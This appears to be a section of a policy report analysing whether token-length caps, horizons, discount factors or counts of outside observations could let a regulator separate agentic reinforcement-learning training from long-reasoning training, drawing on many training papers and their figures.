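Length limits are motivated by concern about long sequences of actions, and token count is a poor proxy for these. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, give an exact formula relating the two. They trained agents that type commands into a computer's terminal to imitate a stronger model's transcripts, without reinforcement learning, and varied how many tokens of each transcript they used.

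Let τ be a transcript and n_t(τ) the number of tokens in it up to and including action number t. A limit of K tokens then leaves room for this many decisions:

H_K(τ) = max{t : n_t(τ) ≤ K}

H_K is the index of the last action the agent completes before the tokens run out. It never decreases as K increases, so a tighter token limit restricts the actions in any given transcript. But the number of tokens per action differs from one transcript to the next.

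With K at 12,288 tokens, one of the cut-offs that Dang and colleagues tried, an agent that uses 300 tokens per action could complete 40 actions, and one that reasons at length and uses 4,000 per action could complete 3. A mathematics model that writes 60,000 tokens before giving its answer, which is its only action, would complete none. To let the mathematics model finish, a regulator would have to raise K to at least 60,000, which would allow the first agent to take 200 actions in one episode.

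The same spread exists within real training runs. In Tao and colleagues' set-up, a turn can contain up to 4,096 tokens from the model and 2,048 from a tool. An agent that used the full allowance every turn would fit 7 turns into its 48,000 tokens, whereas one that averaged 800 tokens per turn would reach the limit of 60 turns. In *Maco-RL*'s first stage, a model could use its 128,000 tokens for 16 turns of 8,000 tokens each or 150 turns of about 850.

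Token limits still affect behavior. Dang and colleagues found that agents trained on about the first 4,000 tokens of each transcript tended to stop too early, while those trained on 16,000 often continued longer than necessary. Successful attempts averaged 10.8 steps after training with the 12,000-token cut-off and 12.7 steps with the 16,000-token one. This gives some support to the idea that training on shorter transcripts makes agents less persistent. The effect on ability was small, though. Agents trained on the shortest transcripts solved 24 of the test tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 29 for the best version. These agents learned by copying a teacher, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

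### What counts towards the length

Even a single episode can have several lengths, depending on which tokens are counted. Suppose an agent makes 50 searches, writing 120 tokens for each and getting back 1,500 tokens of results each time. It has written 6,000 tokens, but the full transcript contains 81,000. If the software around the model deletes the results of all but the last five searches, the model's final context holds about 13,500. A threshold of 50,000 tokens would flag this episode only if it were applied to the full transcript.

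LexiHorizon works much like this. It keeps all of its own reasoning but only the last five tool results, with a short marker in place of each older one. Nong and colleagues compared it with a version that kept everything:

| Version | Average tool calls | Average final context (tokens) | 95th percentile of final context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all tool results | 29.5 | 51,255 | 120,819 |
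| Keeps the last five | 54.9 | 19,303 | 28,325 |

The version whose context was less than half as long made almost twice as many tool calls. Nong and colleagues think that old search results had been distracting the agent, and that removing them let it search for longer. A regulator who measured context length would have seen it fall even though the agent took more actions.

LexiHorizon's training software can also reset an attempt that grows too long without reaching an answer, discarding it and restarting the model from the original question. Nong and colleagues therefore distinguish all the tokens the model generated from those in the attempt it finally kept, and train only on the kept attempt. If an agent abandoned two attempts of 40,000 tokens each and then succeeded in 15,000, it would have generated 95,000 tokens, but the training data would contain only the last 15,000.

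Developers also split episodes into pieces when training agents on very long tasks. KLong's episodes are far longer than the model's context window, so Liu, Ma and colleagues split each one into overlapping sections that fit, each starting with the task description and the research paper. *FALCA* (2026) describes a search agent whose finished episodes are divided at each point where the agent updated its context. An inspector who read the maximum sequence length in either system's training code would learn how long the pieces were but not how many made up an episode.

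A careful rule could define an episode as everything between the prompt and the final reward, however the developer stores it. That would cover most cases, but training like KLong's could still lead to disputes. KLong assigns a reward to every section, so a company could argue that each section is a separate episode. KLong also limits episodes by time, in successive stages of two, four and six hours, and carries unfinished attempts over into the next round of training. A count of tokens per round would miss what the agent had done in earlier rounds.

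A token threshold would work best if it counted the full transcript, because tool output lengthens agentic episodes but not single-turn reasoning. Even then, an agentic episode with four short searches would be shorter than a mathematics response with 60,000 tokens of reasoning.

### Using the average or the maximum

A law would apply to a training run, which may contain millions of episodes, so a regulator needs one number to represent them all. The obvious candidates are the length of the longest episode and the average episode length.

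The longest episode is nearly always as long as the cap allows. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run, for example, contained about 5.3 million responses. If only one response in a million exceeded some threshold, the chance that at least one would do so during the run would be over 99%. In practice, a rule based on the longest episode is therefore a rule based on the cap. One advantage is that everyone knows the cap before training starts. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's cap is higher than VSearcher's and TRACE's in the table, so the rule would flag the reasoning model first.

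Judging episodes by their step limit would also exaggerate how long agents usually work. *DeskCraft* (2026) tested Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on tasks in professional desktop software, with a limit of 300 steps. The model completed 17.0% of the tasks within 25 steps and 34.3% within 100, so about half of the tasks it completed within 100 steps took no more than 25. It completed another 13 tasks between steps 100 and 200, and none after that.

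An average reflects what the model does, and a few extreme episodes won't distort it much. But a developer can easily dilute it with short episodes. If a run contains nine arithmetic problems of 1,000 tokens for every agentic episode of 100,000, its average is 10,900 tokens, not far above Light-R1's, even though the model practises long autonomous work in one episode out of ten. A high percentile would be harder to dilute, since the 95th percentile of that run is 100,000 tokens, but a developer could still lower it by adding arithmetic until agentic episodes made up less than 5% of the run.

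### Raising the threshold every year

Reasoning has become longer, so a threshold that is generous one year may be far too low the next. DeepSeek allowed its V4 models nearly six times as many tokens for reasoning in testing as it had allowed DeepSeek-R1-Zero in training. Because one limit applied to testing and the other to training, the comparison shows only roughly how fast reasoning has lengthened. A legislature could plausibly respond with a threshold that rises on a fixed schedule.

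Raising the threshold would protect reasoning training but allow longer and longer agentic episodes. A threshold of 384,000 tokens would be high enough for DeepSeek's maximum-effort reasoning, but it would also be above every agentic training cap in the table. LexiHorizon writes about 110 tokens per tool call, if its averages describe similar episodes. At that rate, an agent could make more than 3,000 calls before reaching the threshold.

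Agents also don't necessarily need more tokens as they improve. LexiHorizon wrote 38% fewer tokens per episode than the model its developers started from, and answered more questions correctly. If reasoning responses get longer while agents use fewer tokens, each increase in the threshold will make it less effective for separating the two.

Osogami's proposal for limiting consecutive actions also allows the limit to increase, but only after experience has shown that slightly shorter sequences are very safe. Reaching a scheduled date provides no such evidence. The schedule would have to follow either the current length of reasoning, which has no obvious connection to the danger from agents, or a forecast of that length, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

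### Setting a threshold for each domain

A regulator could instead set a high limit for mathematics, where long chains of thought are normal, and a low one for web search, where a long episode probably means many actions. This is the most promising of the three repairs because it avoids applying the same limit to a short search and a long proof, which is where a single threshold fails.

But a regulator would then be separating reasoning from agentic episodes mostly by domain. A regulator who knows that a run consists of web searches already knows that it is agentic, whatever its length. A low limit could still restrict how far such agents go, which may be worth doing, but it would not identify them.

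Episode length also varies widely within one domain. Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on the same questions with four methods that differ in how they divide credit for a correct answer. In their standard set-up, the agents averaged between 1.6 and 3.0 searches, while the agent in *REDSearcher*, on harder questions, averaged about 100. A single limit for search agents would be either too high to affect the first group or too low for the second.

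Programming is harder still, because it includes both puzzles that a model answers in a single response and projects in which an agent edits files and runs tests. The puzzles can require very long reasoning, while *Maco-RL*'s software agents had to stop at 128,000 tokens, so a regulator would still have to separate reasoning from agentic episodes within this domain. Mathematics presents some of the same difficulty, since a model that proves theorems using a proof checker may make hundreds of tool calls under a limit meant for pure reasoning.

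Training runs also mix domains. *Maco-RL* combines several kinds of task in the same training, each with its own budget. A regulator would have to apply separate limits to parts of a run and trust the developer's labels for them. Developers would have an incentive to label tasks "mathematics", because that label would allow more tokens.

### How a run can drift across the line

Responses can lengthen as a model learns, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, so a run can cross a fixed threshold while its code, data and settings stay the same. Suppose the legal threshold is an average of 10,000 tokens, and a mathematics run starts at an average of 6,000 that grows by 1% every 50 steps. The run will cross the threshold after about 2,600 steps, even though the training has not become more agentic.

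Agentic episodes also change in length during training. Tao and colleagues saw interactions become longer, and they lengthened sooner with the new method than with ordinary GRPO. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the agent opened steadily more web pages. In *REDSearcher*, however, the agent's average fell from 100.6 tool calls to 90.1 during reinforcement learning. A limit of 95 calls would have flagged the average episode at the start but not at the end.

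Chance also affects whether a batch exceeds the threshold when the run's average is close to it. If a run's true average is 9,800 tokens per response, with a standard deviation of 10,000, the average of a batch of 512 independent responses will typically be off by about 440 tokens, and roughly a third of batches will exceed 10,000. Real batches vary more because they contain several responses to each question, so a few hard questions can raise the whole average. A regulator could reduce this variation by averaging over the entire run, but would then know the result only after training ended.

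Basing the rule on the cap would avoid these surprises, because the cap changes only when a developer changes it. But developers also change caps in the course of ordinary engineering. Partway through the first stage of training, *Maco-RL* cut the budget for one type of agentic task from 128,000 tokens to 64,000, and in the second stage it reduced the budget for software tasks to 96,000. With a threshold of 100,000 tokens, training on both types of task would have moved from the agentic side to the reasoning side, even though the model used tools throughout.

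A fall in average episode length is more troubling than a rise, because shorter episodes can be a sign of skill. As the agent in *REDSearcher* made fewer tool calls, its average score on four benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 51.3, and the researchers concluded that it had learned to search more efficiently. A rule based on average length would become more lenient towards such an agent as it became more capable.

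## What a cap on response length would cost mathematics and coding

A regulator could stop trying to separate reasoning from agentic training and set one low limit for both. How much this would lower accuracy in mathematics and coding depends on how many tokens in a long response help to reach the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when its developers doubled the response cap, which suggests that many do. But other researchers have since cut responses by two thirds or more with little loss of accuracy. Much of the disagreement disappears when one looks at hard problems separately, because a cap lowers accuracy most on those.

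### Raising the cap in stages

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA recorded in *AceReason-Nemotron* what happened to a model under successive caps on response length. They started from small models that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained these on about 49,000 mathematics problems, then on programming puzzles, and raised the cap from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000 along the way.

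Under the first cap, the 7-billion-parameter model had to compress its reasoning, and at first it solved fewer AIME 2024 problems than before training. It needed 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. When the researchers doubled the cap to 16,000 tokens, the average response grew from 4,000 tokens to about 6,500 within 500 steps, and accuracy rose from 55% to 62%. Response length and accuracy then levelled off until the next increase in the cap. The table also gives scores on LiveCodeBench, a test made from recent programming contest problems.

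| Stage | Response cap (tokens) | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| Mathematics | 8,000 | About 55% | – |
| Mathematics | 16,000 | 62.2% | – |
| Harder mathematics | 24,000 | 65.9% | 44.4% |
| Programming | 24,000, then 32,000 | 66.9% | 51.8% |
| Mathematics | 32,000 | 69.0% | 51.8% |

With a permanent cap of 8,000 tokens, the model might have ended up no better at AIME than when it started. A cap of 16,000 would have kept about half of the total gain. It would also have ruled out the programming stage as it was run, since all of that training used caps of 24,000 or more.

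These differences overstate the effect of length, because each stage also added training steps and some stages used harder problems. In the 24,000-token stage, training on only the hardest problems raised accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 1.1 points for the full set. The researchers had also removed every mathematics problem that DeepSeek-R1 could solve in fewer than 2,000 tokens, so a cap would affect their training set more than most.

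After the cap doubled from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the average response was still under 8,000 tokens. The higher cap still helped, presumably because a minority of long responses could now finish. A regulator could not have told from the average that 8,000 tokens was too low.

A low cap at the start of training did no lasting harm, though a cap that never rose would. The schedule that started at 8,000 tokens overtook one that started at 16,000, and training that started at 24,000 took much longer and gained very little.

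### Scores with and without thinking

*DeepSeek-V4* reports much larger differences. Its developers tested the same models in three modes: without a chain of thought, with high reasoning effort and with maximum effort. These are the scores of the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| | No thinking | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window in testing (tokens) | 8,000 | 128,000 | 384,000 |
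| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 82.9% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| HMMT, February 2026 (student mathematics tournament) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.8% | 89.8% | 93.5% |
| Apex (very hard competition mathematics) | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |

The modes differ in training as well as length, so the first column does not show the effect of an 8,000-token cap. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for the modes, each with its own length penalty and context window, and then taught a single model to imitate the specialists. The maximum mode also gets an instruction to check every step, and on mathematics problems the Pro model's prompt includes a request for a rigorous proof. In the first mode, the model has learned to answer without a chain of thought, so its score is weak evidence of what it could do with 8,000 tokens of reasoning.

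V4-Flash has less than a fifth as many parameters as V4-Pro, yet without thinking it scored 40.8% on HMMT, nine points higher than V4-Pro. With thinking, V4-Pro was slightly ahead. The score without thinking must therefore reflect something besides ability and available length, most likely how DeepSeek trained that mode.

The step from high to maximum effort is more informative about a cap, although training differs there too. When the window tripled, scores rose by 1.2 points on HMMT, 3.7 on LiveCodeBench and 10.9 on Apex. A limit of 128,000 tokens would therefore hardly affect results on tournament mathematics like HMMT, but could lower the Apex score by more than a quarter.

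### Putting a price on tokens

Developers have reasons of their own to shorten responses, since every token costs money and time. Instead of a fixed limit, many use a length penalty. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the formula behind that model's effort setting. During reinforcement learning, the prompt states an effort level b on a scale from 1 to 100, and the reward includes this term:

length penalty = −min{C_max, k(b) × ℓ / L_norm}

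k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a reference length, and k(b) is the penalty rate for tokens at effort b. The rate equals k₀ at b_min, the lowest effort level used in training, and falls by about 63% each time the effort rises by τ. C_max limits the total deduction, so beyond a certain length extra tokens don't increase it.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, k₀ is 0.2, L_norm is 10,000 tokens, b_min and τ are both 25, and C_max is 0.5. At effort 25, a correct response with 20,000 reasoning tokens scores 0.60 and one with 10,000 scores 0.80, so training strongly favours the shorter one. At effort 100 the scores are 0.98 and 0.99, so length hardly matters. The algorithm compares responses only with others at the same effort level, so short responses at effort 25 don't put long ones at effort 100 at a disadvantage.

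Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 lifted the finished model's average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Most of the improvement came by settings between 60 and 80, with less than half the tokens. Raising the setting also lengthens the model's agentic episodes.

The gains varied widely across the eight tests. LiveCodeBench improved by 2.6 points and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 1.3. On AIME 2026, the average response grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400, and the model reached 100%. On MathArena Apex, the average response grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100, and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%, which accounts for more than half of the improvement in the average score.

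A cap of 30,000 tokens would therefore leave the typical AIME response intact even at maximum effort, but would cut off many Apex responses even at effort 25. Comparing these effort levels is cleaner than comparing DeepSeek-V4's modes, because DeepSeek trained the levels together and varied only the stated effort and the token penalty, whereas each of V4's modes began as a separate specialist model. But V4.1-Flash's training included long reasoning, which may improve its low-effort answers. A model trained without long reasoning might do worse with the same number of tokens.

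### How much length is dispensable

*Re²* showed that some responses are long because they are failing. Even among 128 responses to the same problem, the longer ones were less often correct. When the researchers restarted the model from the first fifth of a wrong response, its chance of success had in most cases already dropped significantly. The remaining four fifths were then largely wasted, although cutting them off would not by itself have produced a right answer.

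The training method also affects length. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) compares GRPO with a simpler method that drops some of its corrections. On the harder problems of the MATH dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the simpler method settled at 400 to 600 tokens per response, compared with 700 to 900 under GRPO. It was also slightly more accurate. These are short responses to fairly easy problems, so the reduction may not carry over to problems that take tens of thousands of tokens.

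Two methods from 2025 show how far developers can reduce length deliberately. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow instructions such as "Think for 2,000 tokens." Its reward was:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

A response that is 1,000 tokens longer or shorter than requested has its reward reduced by 0.3. For a second version, L1-Max, the requested length is an upper limit, and the reward is higher for responses that finish below it. On four mathematics tests, L1-Max averaged 47.8% with about 820 tokens per response. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning training, averaged 45.6% with 840.

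L1's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of response length, so each doubling of the length improved it by about the same amount. Going from 500 tokens to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, with half as many extra tokens. The version trained to match an exact length scored about 1% below a comparison model trained with the same 4,000-token context but no length instructions. Most of that gap came from AIME, where the comparison model could write very long chains of thought for complex problems.

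*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a method closer to a legal cap, because any response longer than 4,000 tokens earned no reward. Earlier attempts at this had lost accuracy, which the researchers blame on the training algorithm. Early in training, almost half of the questions produced no reward, mainly because all 16 responses to a question ran over the limit. The cut-offs also made the scores noisier, and the algorithm's clipping often blocked learning from rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to start a new line of reasoning. The researchers normalised the scores over a whole batch of questions, loosened the clipping, and left out any question whose 16 responses all earned the same reward.

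| Model | Training limit (tokens) | AIME 2024, before and after | Average tokens on AIME, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 4,000 | 29.8%, 34.4% | 16,916, 3,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 4,000 | 55.4%, 55.6% | 13,241, 3,230 |
| Nemotron 8B | 6,000 | 66.4%, 63.5% | 9,899, 3,867 |
| Nemotron 8B, merged with the original | 6,000 | 66.4%, 66.7% | 9,899, 5,013 |

Across five mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 69% shorter, and its accuracy improved slightly on every test. The stronger Nemotron model lost almost three points on AIME. Liu, Dong and colleagues suspect that publicly available training problems are too easy for a model that strong. They recovered the loss by merging the model trained under their limit with the original, which had been trained without it, so a developer bound by a permanent cap could not do the same.

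Both methods also started from models that had already learned to reason at length. L1's starting model had trained with responses of up to 24,000 tokens, and the DeepSeek-R1 models had learned from a much larger model's long chains of thought. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that their training in effect distils long reasoning into shorter forms. So these experiments show that a developer can shorten a model's reasoning once it has learned the skill, but not that a model could learn the skill under the same limit. If the cap applied to every developer, eventually none would have a long-reasoning model to start from.

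Both Liu, Dong and colleagues and Chen, Yang and colleagues started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 55.6% on AIME 2024 under the 4,000-token limit and 69.0% after the stages that ended at 32,000. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different problems and amounts of training, and only one was trying to save tokens, but it suggests that a permanent cap of 4,000 tokens would have lowered this model's score by about 13 points.

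### Which problems a cap removes first

Under a limit of 4,000 tokens, a developer could still train a reasoning model that solves over 90% of the MATH dataset and more than half of AIME 2024. The limit would mainly remove problems that need more tokens than it allows. If a problem takes 20,000 tokens to solve and the cap is 8,000, all 16 responses fail and the model learns nothing from the problem, unless one response happens to guess the answer, in which case training reinforces the guess.

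A length penalty can avoid much of this damage. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* justifies its penalty formula by assuming that a model keeps reasoning until the next token would raise its chance of success by less than the penalty for that token. Under the same penalty per token, the model would stop early on an easy problem and much later on a hard one where progress is slow but steady. A fixed cap lets the model waste tokens on easy problems up to the limit, and stops it on hard problems while more reasoning would still help.

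Some developers explicitly scale the length penalty to the problem's difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on a correct response by s^γ, where s is the share of attempts that solve the problem and γ is a constant. If γ is 1, a correct response to a problem that the model solves one time in ten receives a tenth of the normal penalty. Cruder penalties act more like a cap. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that applying the same penalty to every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on AIME. The paper's own method was as accurate as a version that spread the total penalty evenly over the steps, but used an average of 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676.

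Lawmakers could hardly write these methods into law, because they would have to define how difficult each problem is for each model, and that changes as the model learns. They could only set the cap high enough to allow for hard problems, which would also allow for agents that take hundreds of actions.

Any particular cap should do less harm as training methods improve. A limit of 4,000 tokens would have severely hurt the original 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's performance on AIME, where it averaged more than 13,000 tokens, but its successor from *DLER* does equally well within the limit. However, developers can also use these gains in efficiency to attempt harder problems. The cap would then continue to hold back work on the most difficult mathematics and programming, even after problems that used to be difficult required far fewer tokens.

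### Caps on training and caps on use

A cap on training episodes limits how long a model may reason during training, while a cap on use limits how long the finished model may reason about a problem. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) calls these limits H_train and H_test, and says that a model can extrapolate if it becomes more accurate when H_test is larger than H_train. For example, a model trained under a cap of 8,000 tokens might solve 50% of a test's problems with 8,000 tokens and 60% with 64,000. A law that limited only training would then reduce the model's accuracy by less than its score at 8,000 tokens suggests.

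Whether a model extrapolates depends on what it learned under the cap. *e3* (2025) found that training with a budget of 4,000 tokens gave the best results when the test budget was also 4,000. But training at that budget suppressed the exploration that would have let the model benefit from a larger one, because responses counted as failures even if they might have succeeded with more tokens. The *DLER* models also kept producing short responses when the limit was raised. Their developers allowed 32,000 tokens in testing, eight times the training limit, but the 7-billion-parameter model used an average of only 3,230 on AIME.

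A cap on response length during use would hold back even a model that extrapolates well, but people could partly get around it by asking for many short answers at once. To get at least one correct answer on 83% of AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter *DLER* model needed 256 parallel responses and about 85 seconds per question, while the original model needed 16 responses and 221 seconds. Asking for many answers works best where a program can recognise the correct one, as it often can with a programming puzzle that comes with tests.

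If a model trained on short episodes can reason well for much longer in use, a regulator who limits only training will do little harm to mathematics and coding. The limit will also provide less protection, because it does not keep the finished model's reasoning short.

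## Outside observations as the distinguishing feature

A token count doesn't distinguish text the model wrote, such as a page of algebra, from text it only read, such as a web page. Researchers have used reinforcement learning theory, which describes episodes in more detail, to define what makes training agentic. Their usual criterion is the horizon, but this changes with how a researcher chooses to describe the episode. Counting outside observations largely avoids this problem.

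### States, actions and observations

The standard description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) defines an MDP by five parts: the possible states of the environment, the available actions, the probability of each next state after an action, the reward, and a discount factor. In chess, the state is the position on the board, the actions are the legal moves, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that still matters. The discount factor, γ, reduces the value of later rewards. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, so if γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35. The horizon, T, is the number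 of actions in an episode.

In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation after each action that reveals only part of the state. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text-based household game, in which the agent has to heat an apple and put it on a side table. The apple has a location from the start, but the agent sees only what is in front of it. It finds bread, an egg and a lettuce on the dining table, then a pan and a potato on a countertop. Neither place has an apple, but each observation narrows down where the apple could be.

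### A horizon of one step or many

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than 500 works, use these definitions to contrast agentic training with earlier reinforcement learning on language models:

| | Single-response training | Agentic training |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt, after which one response ends the episode | Changes as the model acts, and the model sees only part of it |
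| Actions | Text | Text, tool calls and other commands |
| Horizon | T = 1 | T > 1 |
| Reward | One score for the response | A score for completing the task, sometimes with smaller rewards for progress |
| Training maximises | The expected value of r(a) | The expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ), with 0 < γ < 1 |

Here a is an action, s is a state, and r and R are the rewards. The survey calls the left-hand column preference-based fine-tuning, but the column also includes models graded by fixed rules, such as DeepSeek-R1. By this account, a DeepSeek-R1-Zero response of 65,536 tokens is an episode with a horizon of 1, while the search for the apple already has a horizon of 2 when the agent reaches the countertop.

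The horizon is 1 only because the survey treats the whole response as a single action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* instead treats each token as an action and the prompt plus all the tokens so far as the state. *Hista and Numca* (2026) does the same, as does *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) in its description of single-turn training. With each token as an action, the same response has a horizon of 65,536. *SHAPE* (2026) divides a response into segments and treats each segment as a step, so segments of 512 tokens would give a horizon of 128.

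None of these descriptions is wrong. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prove that describing an agent's output token by token or turn by turn gives the same expected reward when γ is 1. A turn here is everything the model writes before the environment responds. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

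log π(a | h) = Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | h, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

In this formula, π is the model's policy, h is the history before the turn, a is the whole turn and aᵢ is its i-th token. The episode also ends at the same point and earns the same reward under both descriptions. A single-turn reasoning episode is the case with one turn, so the training itself cannot determine whether its horizon is 1 or 65,536.

Developers may still have practical reasons to prefer one description. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to target squares. The average reward was 2.90 when the algorithm treated each token as an action and 3.74 when it treated each turn as an action. A developer who switched from tokens to turns to get the higher reward could report a much shorter horizon, although the model would still be playing the same game.

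A company that declared "a horizon of 50" without giving the unit would therefore tell a regulator almost nothing. In Liang and colleagues' ALFWorld training, an episode could run to 50 turns of up to 512 tokens each, or 25,600 tokens of the model's own text, while 50 tokens is only a sentence or two. Even the number of turns and the number of actions can differ. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to 5 turns and 10 actions per episode because its agents could make several moves in one turn.

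Training software doesn't settle what counts as a step either. Of the six frameworks for training agents that Cheng and colleagues compared, two use the token as the basic step, two use the interaction with the environment, and two don't specify.

### Distance to the reward

A regulator could look at the reward horizon instead, which is closer to the original worry about agents that act for the sake of a distant reward. But both kinds of training often give a single reward at the end, so measuring the horizon in tokens has the same problem as a length threshold. The first token of a DeepSeek-R1-Zero response can be 65,535 tokens away from its reward, while the model in Liang and colleagues' household game writes at most 25,600 tokens before the final reward, so the mathematics model has the longer horizon. Measuring in hours would make the result depend on the speed of the chips and tools.

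Developers can also add rewards during an episode. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in TextWorld, a text adventure in which an agent explores rooms and handles objects. With one algorithm, the agent completed 41% of its tasks when a reward came every 10.2 steps on average, 29% at an intermediate setting, and 58% when a reward came every 1.2 steps. A limit on the distance to the nearest reward would thus permit the most successful of these agents and might forbid one that did worse. Adding rewards would be a harder way to reduce the distance to the last reward, but measuring that distance requires the same choice of unit as measuring the horizon.

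### Discount factors in current training

The survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests the discount factor as another test, since its formula for agentic training has a discount below 1, while single-response training needs none. Published training methods don't follow this pattern. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses a discount below 1 for mathematics problems that a model answers in a single response. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes an agent trained with a discount below 1, but several other agents were trained with a discount of exactly 1.

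| Training | Kind | Discount factor | Applied per |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hista and Numca* | Reasoning | 1 | Token |
| Ayoub and colleagues | Reasoning | Below 1 | Reasoning token |
| *SHAPE* | Reasoning | At most 1, lower for longer segments | Segment |
| Wang and Ammanabrolu | Agentic | 1 | Token |
| RAGEN, Wang and colleagues | Agentic | 1 | Token |
| Ren and colleagues | Agentic | 1 | Turn |
| Turn-PPO, Li and colleagues | Agentic | 0.99 | Turn |
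| SAPO, Liang and colleagues | Agentic | 0.95 | Turn |
| Kimi-Researcher, Moonshot AI | Agentic | Between 0 and 1 | Step |

Three of the six agentic methods and two of the three reasoning methods use a discount below 1. GRPO in its usual form would not help a regulator here, because it gives every token in an episode the same advantage, however far the token is from the reward.

The effect of the discount factor γ also depends on whether it applies per turn or per token. If γ is 0.99 per turn, the first of 20 turns still receives 83% of the final reward. If it is 0.99 per token, the first of 5,000 tokens receives a share of about 1.5 × 10⁻²². Li and colleagues therefore needed a discount of exactly 1 when they treated each token as an action, though 0.99 worked well per turn. Wang and Ammanabrolu, who also assigned credit per token, saw success fall from 78% to 66% when they lowered γ from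 1 to 0.99 without changing other settings. The drop may have been this small because the commands in their game are only a few words long.

Developers often use a discount simply to save tokens or steps. Ayoub and colleagues show that when γ is close to 1, the discounted value of a model's answers is approximately:

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

Here p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct responses. Suppose a model could learn to solve 80% of problems in 10,000 tokens each, or 78% in 5,000. With γ at 0.99999, the values are about 0.72 and 0.74, so training favours the shorter, slightly less accurate method. With γ at 0.999999, they are about 0.79 and 0.78, so training favours the more accurate method. A suitable discount can therefore shorten responses without making them less accurate, as it did in Ayoub and colleagues' experiments.

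Moonshot AI uses the discount for a similar purpose. In a successful episode of T steps, it multiplies the reward for step i by γ^(T − i). If γ were 0.95, the first step would receive 63% of the reward in a 10-step episode but only 38% in a 20-step one. The discount therefore encourages the agent to finish its research in fewer steps.

A low discount factor may still make a model more short-sighted. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that lowering the discount factor on the correctness reward made a model quickly abandon approaches that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. The model also performed worse when the factor was too low. This is some evidence for the idea behind limits on reward horizons, but it comes from a model that was only reasoning. A regulator might therefore want to know the discount factor, even though it can't show whether the training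 is agentic.

### Counting outside observations

The survey's contrast between T = 1 and T > 1 does work if everyone agrees to count turns. But a turn ends when something outside the model responds, so a rule could count those responses directly. Ren and colleagues write an agent's episode as a sequence:

o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T

In this sequence, o₀ is the prompt, each a is a piece of text from the model, and each later o is an outside observation. The count is the number of outside observations after o₀, which is T because the numbering starts at zero. A single-turn reasoning episode is o₀, a₀, so its count is zero. Describing a₀ as one action, 128 segments or 65,536 tokens would not add an observation.

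Training software normally records what this count requires. When an algorithm adjusts the model, it should change the probabilities only of tokens that the model chose, and not those of a web page that a search engine returned. Liang and colleagues therefore use a mask, a list that marks which tokens the model generated and leaves out the prompt, the observations and the padding. Cheng and colleagues' framework has a similar mask. If 1 stands for a token from the model and 0 for a token from outside, the part of an episode after the prompt might look like this:

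1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1

The count is the number of times a 1 is followed by a 0, which here is two. An inspector would have to ignore the padding, which is unrelated to the environment. Cheng and colleagues also warn that some systems save an episode as ordinary text and convert it back into tokens for training. This can produce different tokens and shift the boundaries in the mask, so the original record is safer to inspect.

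A regulator would still need a convention for counts above zero. If a model sends three searches at once and the software returns all the results together, the regulator could count one observation or three. The same question arises in RAGEN, whose environment can respond once to several moves. Counting each block of outside text is simple, but it would let a developer lower the count by combining results. Counting each result would prevent that. Either way, an episode with no outside text has a count of zero.

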